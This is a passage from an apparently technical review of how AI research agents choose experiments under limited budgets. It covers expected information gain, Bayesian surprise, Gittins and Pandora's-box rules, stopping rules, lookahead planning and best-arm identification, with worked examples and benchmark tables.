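The language model supplies the possibilities, the questions and the probabilities. Only the last step is a calculation, but it matters a great deal. The table shows the average success rate over six language models from 2024 and three sets of 100 targets.

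| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model asks whatever it judges most informative | 30% |
| Full method | 71% |
| The model picks from the proposed questions by its own judgement | 39% |
| No subtraction for noise | 58% |
| No check against earlier replies | 27% |

So a model that could propose good questions was poor at recognising the best ones. Newer models may be better at this. The models also often suggested answers that contradicted earlier replies, and without the check the method did slightly worse than just letting the model ask.

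The subtraction for noise removes questions such as whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. A rule based only on how uncertain the reply is would rate this question highly. But the reply would be almost as hard to predict if the player knew who the celebrity was, so it gives almost no information about who that is. In a second test, the model had five questions to learn a user's taste in films, and without the subtraction the method did no better than letting the model ask freely.

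### AutoDiscovery: searching for surprise

EIG can only compare experiments whose possible results the agent can describe in advance. When an agent explores a data set without a fixed question, it may be easier to run an experiment and then measure how much it learned. A common measure is Bayesian surprise, the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the result:

$$\text{surprise} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\theta \mid y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y) \ln \frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)}.$$

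The average of this quantity over all the results a trial might have is the trial's EIG.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for surprising results. A language model proposes a hypothesis about a data set, then writes and runs code to test it. The system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it, and turns the counts of "true" into two probability distributions. Surprise is the distance between these distributions, and it counts only if the result moves the average belief across 50%. A tree search then favours branches whose earlier hypotheses were surprising.

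Suppose the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before the test and 9 times out of 10 after it. The system's average belief rises from 25% to 55%, and the surprise is 2.4 nats. The surprise is calculated exactly, but only from the model's answers. It also depends on how many times the system asks, so doubling the number of questions would increase it even if the shares of "true" and the evidence stayed the same.

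With 500 experiments on each of 21 data sets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprising hypotheses than other search methods. People with postgraduate science training agreed that 67% of the findings it classed as surprising were surprising. They agreed only 11% of the time when the search instead maximised the model's own rating of its surprise. As in 20 Questions, a calculation from many of the model's simple answers worked better than its direct verbal judgement. However, people rated the hypotheses about equally useful whichever of four rewards guided the search, with average ratings between 0.78 and 0.80.

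AutoDiscovery also rewarded the same lesson more than once, because it always compared the result with what the model believed before the search began. A hypothesis that followed from an earlier finding could still count as a surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Experts in each field judged that earlier findings already pointed to 30% of the surprises in neuroscience and 25% of those in social science.

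Rewarding only the surprises that survived this comparison made no difference to how many the search found. By the time the system calculates the reward, it has already paid for the experiment. Three changes to the choice of experiments did help:

- The system skips a hypothesis if earlier findings have already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
- It prefers hypotheses that are unlike those it has tested.
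- It discards near-duplicates before running them.

Together they produced 31% more surprises under the updated beliefs, or about 41 more per 500 experiments. Discarding duplicates accounted for roughly half of that gain. The same language model supplied both the beliefs used to guide the search and those used to measure its success, so the gain may be smaller under an independent measure.

### EpiCompass: a verbal judgement of what there is to gain

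*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) presents EpiCompass, which applies the idea to hypotheses. An agent trying to discover a hidden law keeps a tree of the formulas it has considered. After each experiment, EpiCompass runs every formula on all the data so far and records which results support or conflict with it. The language model then divides its belief among the formulas and notes what remains unexplained.

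When the agent needs a new hypothesis, the model proposes four and selects the one with the highest "anticipated epistemic gain", which is the sum of progress on existing hypotheses and progress towards new ones. The paper writes this as an equation, but the model judges the gain qualitatively from the candidates and the evidence, without giving either part a numerical value. The model also estimates its beliefs itself instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule. Only the check of formulas against data is clearly based on calculation.

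On NewtonBench, where agents must discover altered laws of physics, the full system was more accurate than a plain agent with the same limit on experiments. Accuracy rose from 47% to 61% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 38% to 53% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 67% to 72% with Muse-Glimmer-30B.

It is less clear how much of this comes from selecting by epistemic gain. The researchers removed components cumulatively. On NewtonBench, accuracy fell from 61% to 58% without belief updates, to 55% without the final answer check as well, and to 48% once the selection step was also gone. But the last removal also took away the extra candidates, so some of those seven points may come from having four hypotheses to choose from. On a chemistry benchmark, the same removal didn't change accuracy. EpiCompass scored 74% there with one candidate at each step, and so nothing to select from, compared with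 79% with four candidates and 64% for the plain agent. About two thirds of the gain over the plain agent therefore came from other parts of the system.

EpiCompass seems to help agents use the evidence they have more than it helps them decide what to look for. In an analysis of 243 NewtonBench runs, the share in which the agent failed to revise a belief despite conflicting evidence fell from 15.7% to 9.5% with EpiCompass. The share in which it explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%.

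### Can noise or a mistake look like a discovery?

Rules that reward any unpredictable result can favor noisy trials, because random results are always surprising. Expected information gain (EIG) avoids this problem if the agent knows how noisy the trial is, because the formula subtracts the uncertainty due to noise.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose a hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, and a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A positive result would be unexpected, but 54% of positive results would be false alarms. An observer who accounts for this would raise their belief from 5% to 46%, which AutoDiscovery's rule would not count as a surprise because the belief stays below 50%. A model that ignores the chance of a false alarm might raise its belief to 90%, and the search would then look for more findings of the same kind. This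 error comes from how the model updates its beliefs, not from the definition of surprise.

Coding errors seem to have been rare in AutoDiscovery. Annotators checked 175 of its experiments on one data set and judged 98% correctly implemented. But correct code doesn't rule out chance findings or weak tests. Most of the system's surprises were hypotheses that the model had rated as likely but the data failed to support, which can happen even when a hypothesis is true if the data set is too small.

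The safer course is to treat a surprise as a reason to check. *STATEFUL DISCOVERY* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an agent that writes down the effect it expects before each analysis. The agent tests its main hypothesis alongside alternative explanations and possible flaws in the data. If these tests leave questions open, the agent must resolve them before a surprising result can start a new line of investigation. A language-model judge preferred the agent's findings to those of its closest competitor on 31 of 40 tasks, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handling surprise this way. For an agent with a limited trial budget, the same caution may mean using one of its trials to repeat a surprising experiment before building on the result.

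### When the right explanation is not on the list

EIG measures only how much an experiment is expected to teach the agent about the hypotheses it has listed. Suppose the agent with the failing model had listed two explanations, too little data and too narrow a range of tasks, and thought a new format had a 5% chance of helping under either one. Because the chance is the same under both, the EIG of the format test is exactly zero. The agent would never choose that test, however precisely it calculated EIG, even though the format was the problem in the real run.

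Rainforth and colleagues give a more general example. If an agent assumes that the score rises or falls in a straight line with some setting, it will always judge trials at the two extremes to be the most informative. If the true curve peaks in the middle, the agent keeps collecting data that can't reveal the peak. A wrong model does more damage here than in ordinary statistics because it also determines which data the agent collects. Rainforth and colleagues say few practical remedies exist, and that simple rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

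One remedy is for the agent to reserve some probability for explanations it hasn't listed. Suppose it gives 10% to "something else" and 90% to its two explanations, and assumes that under "something else" a new format has a 50% chance of helping. The EIG of the format test then rises from zero to 0.07 nats. That is still low, but it may be enough if the test uses little of the trial budget. If the new format did help, the agent's belief in "something else" would rise from 10% to 53%.

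The agent can also revise its list of hypotheses as it goes. BED-LLM drops possibilities that conflict with the replies and has the model generate new ones, while EpiCompass uses unexplained results to prompt new hypotheses. Both depend on the language model eventually proposing the right answer. If a result was unlikely under every listed hypothesis, the list may be missing the right one, and the agent should look for a new explanation before it computes another EIG. It will see such a result only if it runs trials that could contradict the whole list, so it has reason to use a few on experiments that seem uninformative under its current hypotheses.

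## Planning several trials ahead

An agent with nine trials left will choose eight more experiments after the next one. The next result can improve any of those choices, but one-step rules don't account for this benefit.

### The exact solution

Let $D$ stand for all the results so far and $b$ for the remaining budget. The highest final score the agent can expect is

$$V(D,b)=\max\Bigl\{\max_a \mathbb{E}[f(a)\mid D],\ \max_{x:\,c(x)\le b}\mathbb{E}_y\bigl[V(D\cup\{(x,y)\},\,b-c(x))\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

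The agent either stops and recommends the candidate with the highest predicted score, or spends $c(x)$ of its budget on a trial of $x$, adds the result $y$ to $D$ and chooses again. This is a dynamic program, which is solved backwards from the end. When the remaining budget is too small for another trial, the agent can only stop, so $V$ is easy to compute. Those values give $V$ for the situations one trial earlier, and so on back to the present.

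If all trials cost the same and the agent must recommend something it has tested, the value of running $x$ with $n$ trials left takes a simpler form, which Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, use:

$$v_n(x\mid D)=\mathrm{EI}(x\mid D)+\mathbb{E}_y\Bigl[\max_{x'} v_{n-1}(x'\mid D\cup\{(x,y)\})\Bigr],\qquad v_0=0.$$

The average over $y$ is what the result will be worth to later trials. EI leaves it out.

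These equations are almost never solvable for a real problem. With 20 candidates, results sorted into ten bands and nine trials, there are $200^9$, or about $5\times10^{20}$, possible sequences of choices and results. Many of these differ only in the order of their trials, which saves some work, but real results are continuous and real candidate lists are often longer. An agent that invents new candidates as it goes can't write down the full problem.

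Planning ahead doesn't always change the choice. In the running example, the incumbent scores 70 and the agent predicts 71 for A, 69 for B and 66 for C, with standard deviations of 1, 4 and 8. With two noise-free trials, the best plan is to run C and then B, whatever C scores. EI picks the same two. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026), which studies how to choose measurements before making a prediction, lists conditions that favor one-step rules: the combined benefit of the remaining options is roughly the sum of their separate benefits, the best next choice depends little on results still to come, or costs are nearly equal.

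### Why exploration loses value near the end

Suppose the incumbent scores 70 and ten variants remain. One would score 80 and the other nine 70, but the agent doesn't know which one is better. It can use a trial to test one variant or to run a diagnosis that narrows the search to five. The diagnosis doesn't produce anything the agent could submit, and the agent must test a variant before recommending it.

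| Trials left | Expected gain from testing variants only | Expected gain from diagnosing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

With ten trials left, the diagnosis adds nothing because the agent can test everything. With six left, it adds four points because the agent can then test all five remaining variants. With three left, it adds one point. With one left, it wastes the trial because the agent has no trials left to act on what it learned. EI gives the diagnosis a score of zero in every row, so an agent using EI would never choose it.

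### The Gittins index

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found an exact solution for one kind of bandit problem, in which every trial's payoff counts, as on a live service, but later payoffs count for less. A payoff $t$ trials from now is weighted by $\beta^t$, for some $\beta$ below 1.

Suppose an untried option would pay either 80 per trial (with probability 0.3) or 60 per trial, and one trial reveals which. Its average payoff is 66. The agent can also take a sure payment of $g$ per trial, and it can switch to that payment whenever it likes. The option's Gittins index is the $g$ at which the agent doesn't mind whether it tries the option or takes the payment from the start. With $\beta=0.9$, the weights of all trials sum to 10, and those after the first sum to 9, so

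$$66+9\,(0.3\times 80+0.7g)=10g,$$

which gives $g=76.2$. The option is therefore worth as much as a sure 76.2 per trial, although it pays only 66 on average, because the agent can drop it after one bad result.

Gittins proved that an agent maximises its total discounted payoff by always choosing the arm with the highest index. The agent can therefore solve a small problem for each arm instead of one huge problem covering them all. The proof requires that a trial of one arm gives no information about the others, that an arm doesn't change unless the agent tries it, and that the discount rate stays constant over an unlimited series of trials.

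A trial limit breaks the last condition, because an option's value then falls while the agent is trying other options. If the agent weighs all payoffs equally but has a fixed number of trials, the same option is worth 76.2 per trial with ten trials left, 73.6 with five, 69.2 with two and 66 with one.

Choosing the project with the highest Gittins index can be a mistake when the number of trials is limited. Suppose project P yields 6 points on its first trial, project Q yields nothing on its first trial and 10 points on its second, and neither yields anything after that. With a discount factor of $\beta=0.9$, their indices are 6 and 4.7. Without a deadline, the agent should do P first and then Q. With only two trials, starting with P yields 6 points and leaves Q half finished, whereas using both trials on Q yields 10.

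Most research agents also don't meet the other conditions. Their final recommendation matters more than the payoffs along the way, and a result for one candidate usually provides information about similar ones.

### Pandora's box

In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a problem closer to research. An agent faces closed boxes with unrelated contents. It knows how likely each possible prize is in each box and what the box costs to open. It can open boxes one at a time, stop whenever it likes, and keep the best prize it has found.

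Suppose box 1 costs 10 to open and pays 100 with probability 0.2, while box 2 costs 8 and pays 55 with probability 0.8, and each is otherwise empty. On its own, box 1 has an expected net value of $20-10=10$ and box 2 has $44-8=36$, so box 2 looks like the better box to open first.

Weitzman's rule instead compares reservation values. A box's reservation value is the prize $g$ the agent would need to have in hand for opening the box to be exactly worth its cost. In other words, it is the $g$ at which the expected improvement over $g$ equals the cost:

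$$0.2\,(100-g_1)=10 \;\Rightarrow\; g_1=50,\qquad 0.8\,(55-g_2)=8 \;\Rightarrow\; g_2=45.$$

The agent opens the box with the highest reservation value first, and stops once the best prize it has found is at least as high as every remaining reservation value. Here it opens box 1 first, stops if it finds 100, and opens box 2 if it finds nothing, for an expected total of $-10+20+0.8\times 36=38.8$. If it started with box 2 instead, it would stop after finding 55 and open box 1 after finding nothing, for an expected total of $-8+44+0.2\times 10=38.0$.

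The agent opens box 1 first because, if that fails, it loses only 10 and can still open box 2. If it opened box 2 first, it would usually stop there with 55 and never learn whether box 1 held 100.

In the running example, if trials are noise-free and each carries a penalty equivalent to 0.5 points, the reservation values are 75.2 for C, 72.1 for B and 70.8 for A. Under the rule, the agent runs C first and stops if C scores at least 72.1. Otherwise it runs B, and then runs A only if its best score is still below 70.8. Like EI, the rule assumes that the agent must test a candidate before adopting it.

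### Using reservation values as scores

*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) turns Weitzman's rule into an acquisition function. After every trial, the agent updates its surrogate, recalculates each candidate's reservation value and runs the candidate with the highest one. Past results therefore affect the values of related candidates, but the agent calculates those values as if the remaining candidates' future results were unrelated to each other.

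The usual way to handle unequal costs is to divide EI by cost. This can favor low-cost trials that achieve little, and Xie and colleagues cite a proof that it can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. When all trials cost the same, it also makes the same choice however large that cost is. Reservation values do depend on the size of the cost. For C, the reservation value is 1.1 standard deviations above the predicted mean when a trial costs 0.5 points, 2.1 above it at 0.05 points and 2.9 at 0.005. The rule therefore behaves like an upper confidence bound whose $\kappa$ is determined by the cost of a trial rather than guessed.

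An agent that has a budget but no natural way to weigh a trial's cost against its benefit can multiply all costs by a factor $\lambda$. Xie and colleagues prove that, when the candidates are unrelated, some $\lambda$ makes the rule optimal among policies that stay within the budget on average. A smaller budget requires a larger $\lambda$, which reduces exploration.

The guarantee covers a limit that holds on average, but not a strict one. If the agent in the box example may open only one box, it should open box 2, which is worth 36, but the rule still picks box 1, which is worth 10.

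In simulations with 16 settings, reservation values did much better than a method that planned several trials ahead, but so did the logarithmic version of EI (LogEI) and, when costs were equal, UCB. With 32 settings and equal costs, no method beat random search. On three applied problems, reservation values matched or beat the alternatives for pest control and simulated spacecraft landing, but did poorly at controlling a robot that pushes objects. Xie and colleagues expect reservation values to work best when the main decisions are between very different candidates, because they don't account for how one future trial's result will change predictions for the next.

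### When to stop

The same idea gives a stopping rule, which Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) study in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*. The agent stops when no candidate's EI is greater than its cost. To compare the two, the agent needs to express them in the same units. For example, if an improvement of 0.01 in accuracy is worth 1,000 seconds of computing, each second counts as 0.00001 of accuracy.

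An agent using this rule provably does at least as well on average, after costs, as one that stops after its first trial. This is a weak guarantee, but many other stopping rules failed to meet it in the paper's tests because they kept running trials for small improvements. The new rule ranked among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 of 35 neural network tuning tasks, depending on the cost of trials and how the agent chose them. On two of three tasks in choosing a network's size, simpler rules did better, including one that stops after five trials without progress.

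The researchers don't let any rule stop the search during the first 20 trials, because the surrogate is still unstable. An agent with a budget of nine trials would never reach that point, so these tests provide little evidence of how well it could judge when to stop.

A rule that looks one trial ahead can also stop too early. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, study agents that train many models a little at a time and can pause and resume each one. One more step of training may improve a model too little to cover its cost, yet lead to a later step that improves it a lot, or show that another model deserves the money. They split the value of a step as follows:

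$$\text{value}=\underbrace{\mathrm{EI}-\text{cost}}_{\text{net gain now}}+\underbrace{\text{option value}}_{\text{better choices later}}.$$

Stopping is premature if EI plus the option value exceeds the cost of the next step. On 840 problems small enough to solve exactly, with three models and two further steps each, the one-step rule stopped at the right time in 72.5% of cases. In 89.8% of cases, it lost less than the cost of one step. Most of the loss came when the cost per step was low, because more later steps are then worth taking.

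Vu and colleagues also tested a correction that looks two steps ahead before stopping. According to the surrogate's predictions, this correction can only help. But on real training records, covering three benchmarks at seven prices each, it clearly helped in two of the 21 cases and clearly hurt in three. Letting the surrogate share more information between models helped more consistently. It raised the average result of the one-step rule and made none of the 21 cases significantly worse.

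### Simulating the next few trials

An agent that can't solve the dynamic program can still simulate part of it. In a rollout, the agent picks a candidate, draws a possible result from its surrogate, updates a copy of the surrogate, and uses a simple rule such as EI to choose the next few simulated trials. It repeats the simulation many times and scores the candidate by the average final improvement. In *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?*, Yue and Al Kontar (2019) prove that if the surrogate is right and a consistency condition holds, a rollout does at least as well on average as the simple rule it uses.

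A multi-step tree branches on several possible results of each trial and searches for the best next trial on every branch, instead of leaving that choice to a simple rule. Jiang and colleagues made this fast enough to use by optimising all the choices in the tree at once. They tested it on nine functions that earlier researchers had chosen for their difficulty, with 100 runs per method on each function. A score of 1 means the search went all the way from its best starting result to the true optimum.

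| Method | Average score | Computing time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| EI | 0.576 | 1.2 s |
| Two steps ahead | 0.725 | 7 s |
| Three steps ahead | 0.747 | 40 s |
| Four steps ahead | 0.753 | 198 s |
| Twelve steps, with the last 11 planned as one batch | 0.763 | 16 s |

Most of the average gain came from the second step. Even 198 seconds of computing is short compared with a training run that takes hours, so computing time needn't stop a research agent from planning this way. But the effect varied widely between functions. Looking two steps ahead raised the score from 0.35 to 0.83 on one function and lowered it from 0.63 to 0.48 on another.

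Later comparisons are less favorable to planning ahead. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports tests on a noisy function with many local peaks, using 100 trials and ten runs per method. Looking two steps ahead with EI did no better than LogEI, and doing so with the knowledge gradient did worse than the one-step version when there were ten settings. Jiang and colleagues had compared their trees with ordinary EI, which can stall when its values round to zero, so some of the gain they found may come from a weak baseline. That explanation would also fit the simulations in which LogEI beat a multi-step method.

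Planning seems to help most when a function has several peaks. Lee, Eriksson and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Rollout Strategies for Bayesian Optimization*, found that rollouts of two to six steps beat EI on two functions with many peaks. The rollouts made no difference on a simpler function and did worse than EI on a bowl-shaped one, where EI found the optimum within ten trials.

### When the surrogate misleads the plan

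Each simulated result comes from the surrogate, and the next simulated choice depends on that result, so the surrogate's errors accumulate. Lee and colleagues measured the effect with a budget of seven trials and 2,000 repetitions. When the surrogate described the true functions correctly, agents that looked further ahead did better. When the true functions were much smoother or much rougher than the surrogate assumed, the order reversed, and the agent that looked only one trial ahead did best.

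Yue and Al Kontar suggest choosing how far to look ahead by estimating how much each extra step of planning should gain and comparing that with how large the surrogate's error could be over the remaining trials. The agent uses the shortest plan whose gain exceeds the accumulated error. If no plan up to some maximum length passes, it looks one step ahead. This method needs a sensible limit on the surrogate's error, which is hard to get from a few results.

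Planning ahead matters most to agents with very small budgets, because each trial is a large share of what they have, but these agents also have the fewest results from which to build the surrogate they plan with. In simulations with a correct surrogate, *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) found that looking two steps ahead reduced the harm from starting with too many or too few preliminary trials. An agent that has to guess its surrogate's settings may not get the same benefit. Two or three steps is a reasonable limit if the surrogate has predicted past results well. Otherwise, one step is safer.

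### What batches lose

An agent running trials one at a time can always make the same choices it would have made in a batch, so it should never expect a batch to be worth more than the same number of trials in sequence.

In the example with ten variants, an agent that runs its six trials one at a time is certain to find the good variant, because it can use the first trial for the diagnosis, which narrows the search to five. If it runs all six at once, the diagnosis comes too late to help, so the agent's best option is to test six variants, which gives it a 60% chance of success. With two batches of three, it can run the diagnosis and test two variants in the first batch, then use the results to choose three more, which raises the chance to 80%.

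Batches can also make an agent run trials it would otherwise have skipped. Opening both of Weitzman's boxes at once is worth 37.2 on average, compared with 38.8 for opening them one at a time in the best order. The 1.6 difference arises because the agent also pays to open box 2 in the 20% of cases where box 1 contains 100.

Running trials together loses little when later choices would hardly depend on earlier results. In the running example, the agent runs C and B in any case, so running them together saves time without lowering the expected score. When the results do matter, an agent can first run a small batch of trials whose results could change later choices, and save the rest of its budget for a second batch.

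The twelve-step method in the table above uses batches only for planning. It assumes that the agent will choose its last 11 trials all at once, which makes the calculation much smaller. In practice, the agent runs one trial and then plans again. The method therefore underestimates the benefit of choosing each trial after seeing earlier results, but it scored about as well as the four-step tree in less than a tenth of the time.

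### AgentX: five ways to choose from recorded experiments

*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested selection policies on real research records. AgentX is a system of language-model agents that improves the models behind an industrial recommendation service. Its experiments include reproductions that try a method from a published paper, follow-ups that develop an earlier result, and combinations that merge changes from several earlier experiments.

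The researchers turned past experiments into a replay test. Each time a policy selects a recorded experiment, it uses one trial of its budget and receives the result. A follow-up or combination becomes available only after the policy has selected every experiment it builds on. The main comparison covered four collections: A (348 experiments), B (26), C (21) and E (69). Each policy had three runs per collection, with 20 selections per run, for a total of 60 runs across all policies.

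The five policies were:

- random choice among the available experiments
- greedy choice of the experiment whose parent had scored highest
- a fixed rotation through the types of experiment, with an agent picking the experiment within each type
- a bandit method, Thompson sampling, that chose the type from past success, with an agent picking the experiment
- joint selection, in which the agent chose both the type and the experiment

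The score is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. The last column gives the average number of selections a policy needed to find the best recorded result in collection C.

| Policy | A | B | C | E | Selections needed in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.7737 | 0.8154 | 0.8168 | 0.8154 | – |
| Random | 0.7823 | 0.8231 | 0.8198 | 0.8211 | 18.0 |
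| Greedy | 0.7791 | 0.8231 | 0.8198 | 0.8209 | 13.3 |
| Fixed rotation | 0.7807 | 0.8231 | 0.8198 | 0.8210 | 14.7 |
| Bandit | 0.7825 | 0.8231 | 0.8198 | 0.8216 | 16.7 |
| Joint | 0.7800 | 0.8231 | 0.8198 | 0.8210 | 10.7 |

No policy was consistently best. The bandit method had the highest average in A, largely because one run reached 0.7884. Random choice came second there, ahead of both other policies that used an agent. Joint selection was fastest in C, but its three runs took between 7 and 16 selections, a range that overlaps with those of most other policies. Retraining the same model in A gives AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.002, so some of the differences between recorded experiments are due to chance.

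The test was also too easy in places. All 60 runs met the target of beating the starting model by 0.001, 46 of them with their first selection. Twenty selections cover nearly all of B and C, so the final scores there could hardly differ. Two collections from a setting called D, with three and six experiments, contained no result that met the target, and the researchers ran only the random and greedy policies on them.

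Random choice probably did well partly because the records contain only experiments that people or agents had already thought worth running, often because an earlier result looked promising. An agent choosing among its own untested ideas has no such filter. Still, the agents' extra effort helped little here. Selecting experiments for their 36 runs took about 430 minutes and 97.5 million tokens, while the random and greedy policies needed no language model. Giving the joint policy written summaries of earlier findings didn't consistently improve its results either.

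### Experiments that make others possible

Collection A contained 83 combinations, and none of the 15 runs selected one. In the nine runs that used an agent, no combination became available because the agent never selected all the experiments required for any one combination. The fixed rotation put combinations first in its cycle but had to skip them every time.

In C, by contrast, the best result was a combination of two reproductions, which scored 0.8189 and 0.8190 on their own and 0.8198 together. A policy could find it in three selections, by choosing the two reproductions and then the combination, but the fastest run took seven.

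An agent can miss such a chain if it scores each experiment only by that experiment's own result. Suppose the incumbent scores 70, a simple change X would score 72, and changes P and Q would each score 71. P and Q together would score 75, but the agent must run each separately before it can combine them. The agent can predict these scores accurately but must test whatever it recommends. If it uses EI, it runs X first, because X gains two points. Neither P nor Q alone would then improve on 72, so both have an EI of zero and the agent has no reason to run either, even with a hundred trials left.

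The agent has to look three trials ahead to see the benefit of the combination, because running P and then Q still gains nothing. A rollout that uses EI for its simulated choices can miss the combination at any length, because EI gives the simulated agent no reason to pick Q after P. The agent must therefore plan at least as many trials ahead as the chain contains, or treat the chain as a single option and compare its total value with the number of trials it uses.

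The value of such a chain depends on the budget and on the chance that the combination works. With two trials left, the agent can't finish the chain and should run X. With three left, it must choose between X and the combination. If the combination reaches 75 with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent with 71, the chain is worth more than X only if $71+4p>72$, so $p$ must exceed 25%. With four left, the agent can run both X and the chain, so the chain is worth trying at any $p$ above zero if the other three trials have no better use.

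The actual chance that a combination improves on earlier experiments may be low. In a wider archive of AgentX experiments from the same setting as A, only 5 of 120 combinations beat every experiment they built on, compared with 7 of 77 follow-ups. Agents that never unlocked a combination may therefore have lost less than one might infer from the number 83. They did leave other opportunities unused. At 110 of 120 checks, made after 5 and 10 selections in each run, a better recorded result was still within reach of the remaining budget. After 19 of those 110 checks, the run never improved again.

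Yang and colleagues propose comparing policies that score an experiment only by its expected result with policies that also count the later experiments it makes possible. They left diagnostic experiments out of the replay because a diagnosis may not affect AUC until a later repair uses it.

Some systems plan from the start to test combinations of ideas. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, describe an agent at Meta that typically alternates between testing single ideas and combining the most promising ones. It agrees on the plan with an engineer before using the computing budget. An agent that plans this way has to reserve trials for the combinations before it knows which ideas will work. If too few work, it can use those trials for other experiments.

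## Dividing a fixed number of noisy trials

When results are noisy, one trial per candidate rarely shows which is best, so an agent has to decide how many trials to give each one. In the simplest version, the agent has $K$ unrelated candidates and $T$ trials, and is judged only on its final pick. Statisticians call this fixed-budget best-arm identification, or ranking and selection.

With two equally noisy options, the best plan is to give each half the trials. With three or more, an equal split wastes trials on options that are clearly poor. The agent can do better by using early results to move trials to the options that look close to the best, but it then risks dropping a good option whose early results were poor by chance.

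### Why low cumulative regret leads to worse picks

A rule that keeps cumulative regret low rarely tests options that look poor, because each trial of a poor option adds to the regret. The best of these rules test each inferior option a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the budget. If the best option happens to give poor results in its early trials, the agent may treat it as poor and seldom test it again.

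Suppose trials are pass/fail and the best of five options passes 60% of the time. The chance that it fails $m$ trials in a row is $0.4^m$. If it gets about $\ln T$ trials from a budget of $T$, the chance that it fails them all is 1.5% for a budget of 100 and 0.18% for a budget of 1,000, so ten times the budget makes this only eight times less likely. If 100 trials are instead split equally, the best option gets 20, and the chance that all 20 fail is about one in 90 million.

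Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a rule guarantees that its expected cumulative regret grows no faster than some function $\varepsilon(T)$ on every pass/fail problem. Then for any three or more options with different pass rates below 100%, there is an order of listing them for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(T)},$$

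where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two options and $D$ is a constant that depends on the options. The best possible guarantee on cumulative regret has $\varepsilon(T) = \ln T$, which turns the right-hand side into $\frac{\Delta}{2}T^{-D}$. An equal split has a simple regret that falls exponentially, so it wins once the budget is large enough.

That may take a very large budget. Bubeck and colleagues also show, by theory and simulation, that when the budget is small or moderate, rules designed for low cumulative regret can lead to better final picks than rules with exponential guarantees. So the theorem alone is no reason for an agent with 48 trials to avoid UCB.

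*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) adapts UCB to picking the best option after the last trial by making it explore much more. An option that has had $n$ trials gets a bonus of $\sqrt{a/n}$, where $a$ grows in proportion to the budget rather than to the budget's logarithm. But the best value of $a$ depends on how far apart the options' true scores are, which the agent doesn't know. If $a$ is too small, the agent can abandon the best option after a few unlucky results.

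### Dropping options in stages

Audibert and colleagues also proposed successive rejects, which has no setting to tune. The agent works through $K-1$ phases. In each phase it brings every remaining option up to the same number of trials, then drops the one with the lowest average. When $s$ options remain, that number is

$$\frac{T-K}{L\,s}, \qquad L = \frac12 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1K,$$

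rounded up.

Sequential halving, from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, drops half the options at a time. It divides the budget equally among $\log_2 K$ stages. With 8 options and 48 trials there are three stages of 16 trials each:

1. The agent runs all eight options twice each and keeps the best four.
2. It runs those four options four times each and keeps the best two.
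3. It runs the last two options eight times each and picks the winner.

*Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) proposes a newer schedule. It still drops one option at a time, but it makes the early cuts sooner and saves more trials for the last remaining options.

The table compares the rules on an example in which the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The best option has a true score of 74, one rival has 72.5 and the other six have 65.

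| Rule | Trials per option, from first dropped to finalists | Total | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 48 | 81% |
| Successive rejects | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 10, 10 | 46 | 87% |
| Sequential halving | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 14, 14 | 48 | 91% |
| Khair and Komiyama's schedule | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 14, 14 | 45 | 91% |

The two best options almost always reach the final stage, so the result depends on how many trials they get. The figure for sequential halving assumes the agent averages all 14 results for each finalist. The original version ranks options only by the current stage's results, which lowers the chance to 84%. An agent normally has no reason to discard earlier results.

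This example suits early dropping because six options are clearly bad. If all seven rivals score 71 instead, the equal split finds the best option 82% of the time and the original version of sequential halving finds it 84% of the time. The advantage is small because no option is easy to rule out. Khair and Komiyama's schedule did substantially better than successive rejects on many of their 12 test problems, but they also found conditions in which dropping options early hurt performance.

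Dropping options also helps when an agent has many weak ideas. In the earlier example with 50 trials and 50 ideas, trying ten ideas five times each gains 2.5 points on average. If the agent instead tries the ten ideas three times each, keeps the best four and tries each of them five more times, it still uses 50 trials but gains about 2.9 points.

### Measuring how hard a problem is

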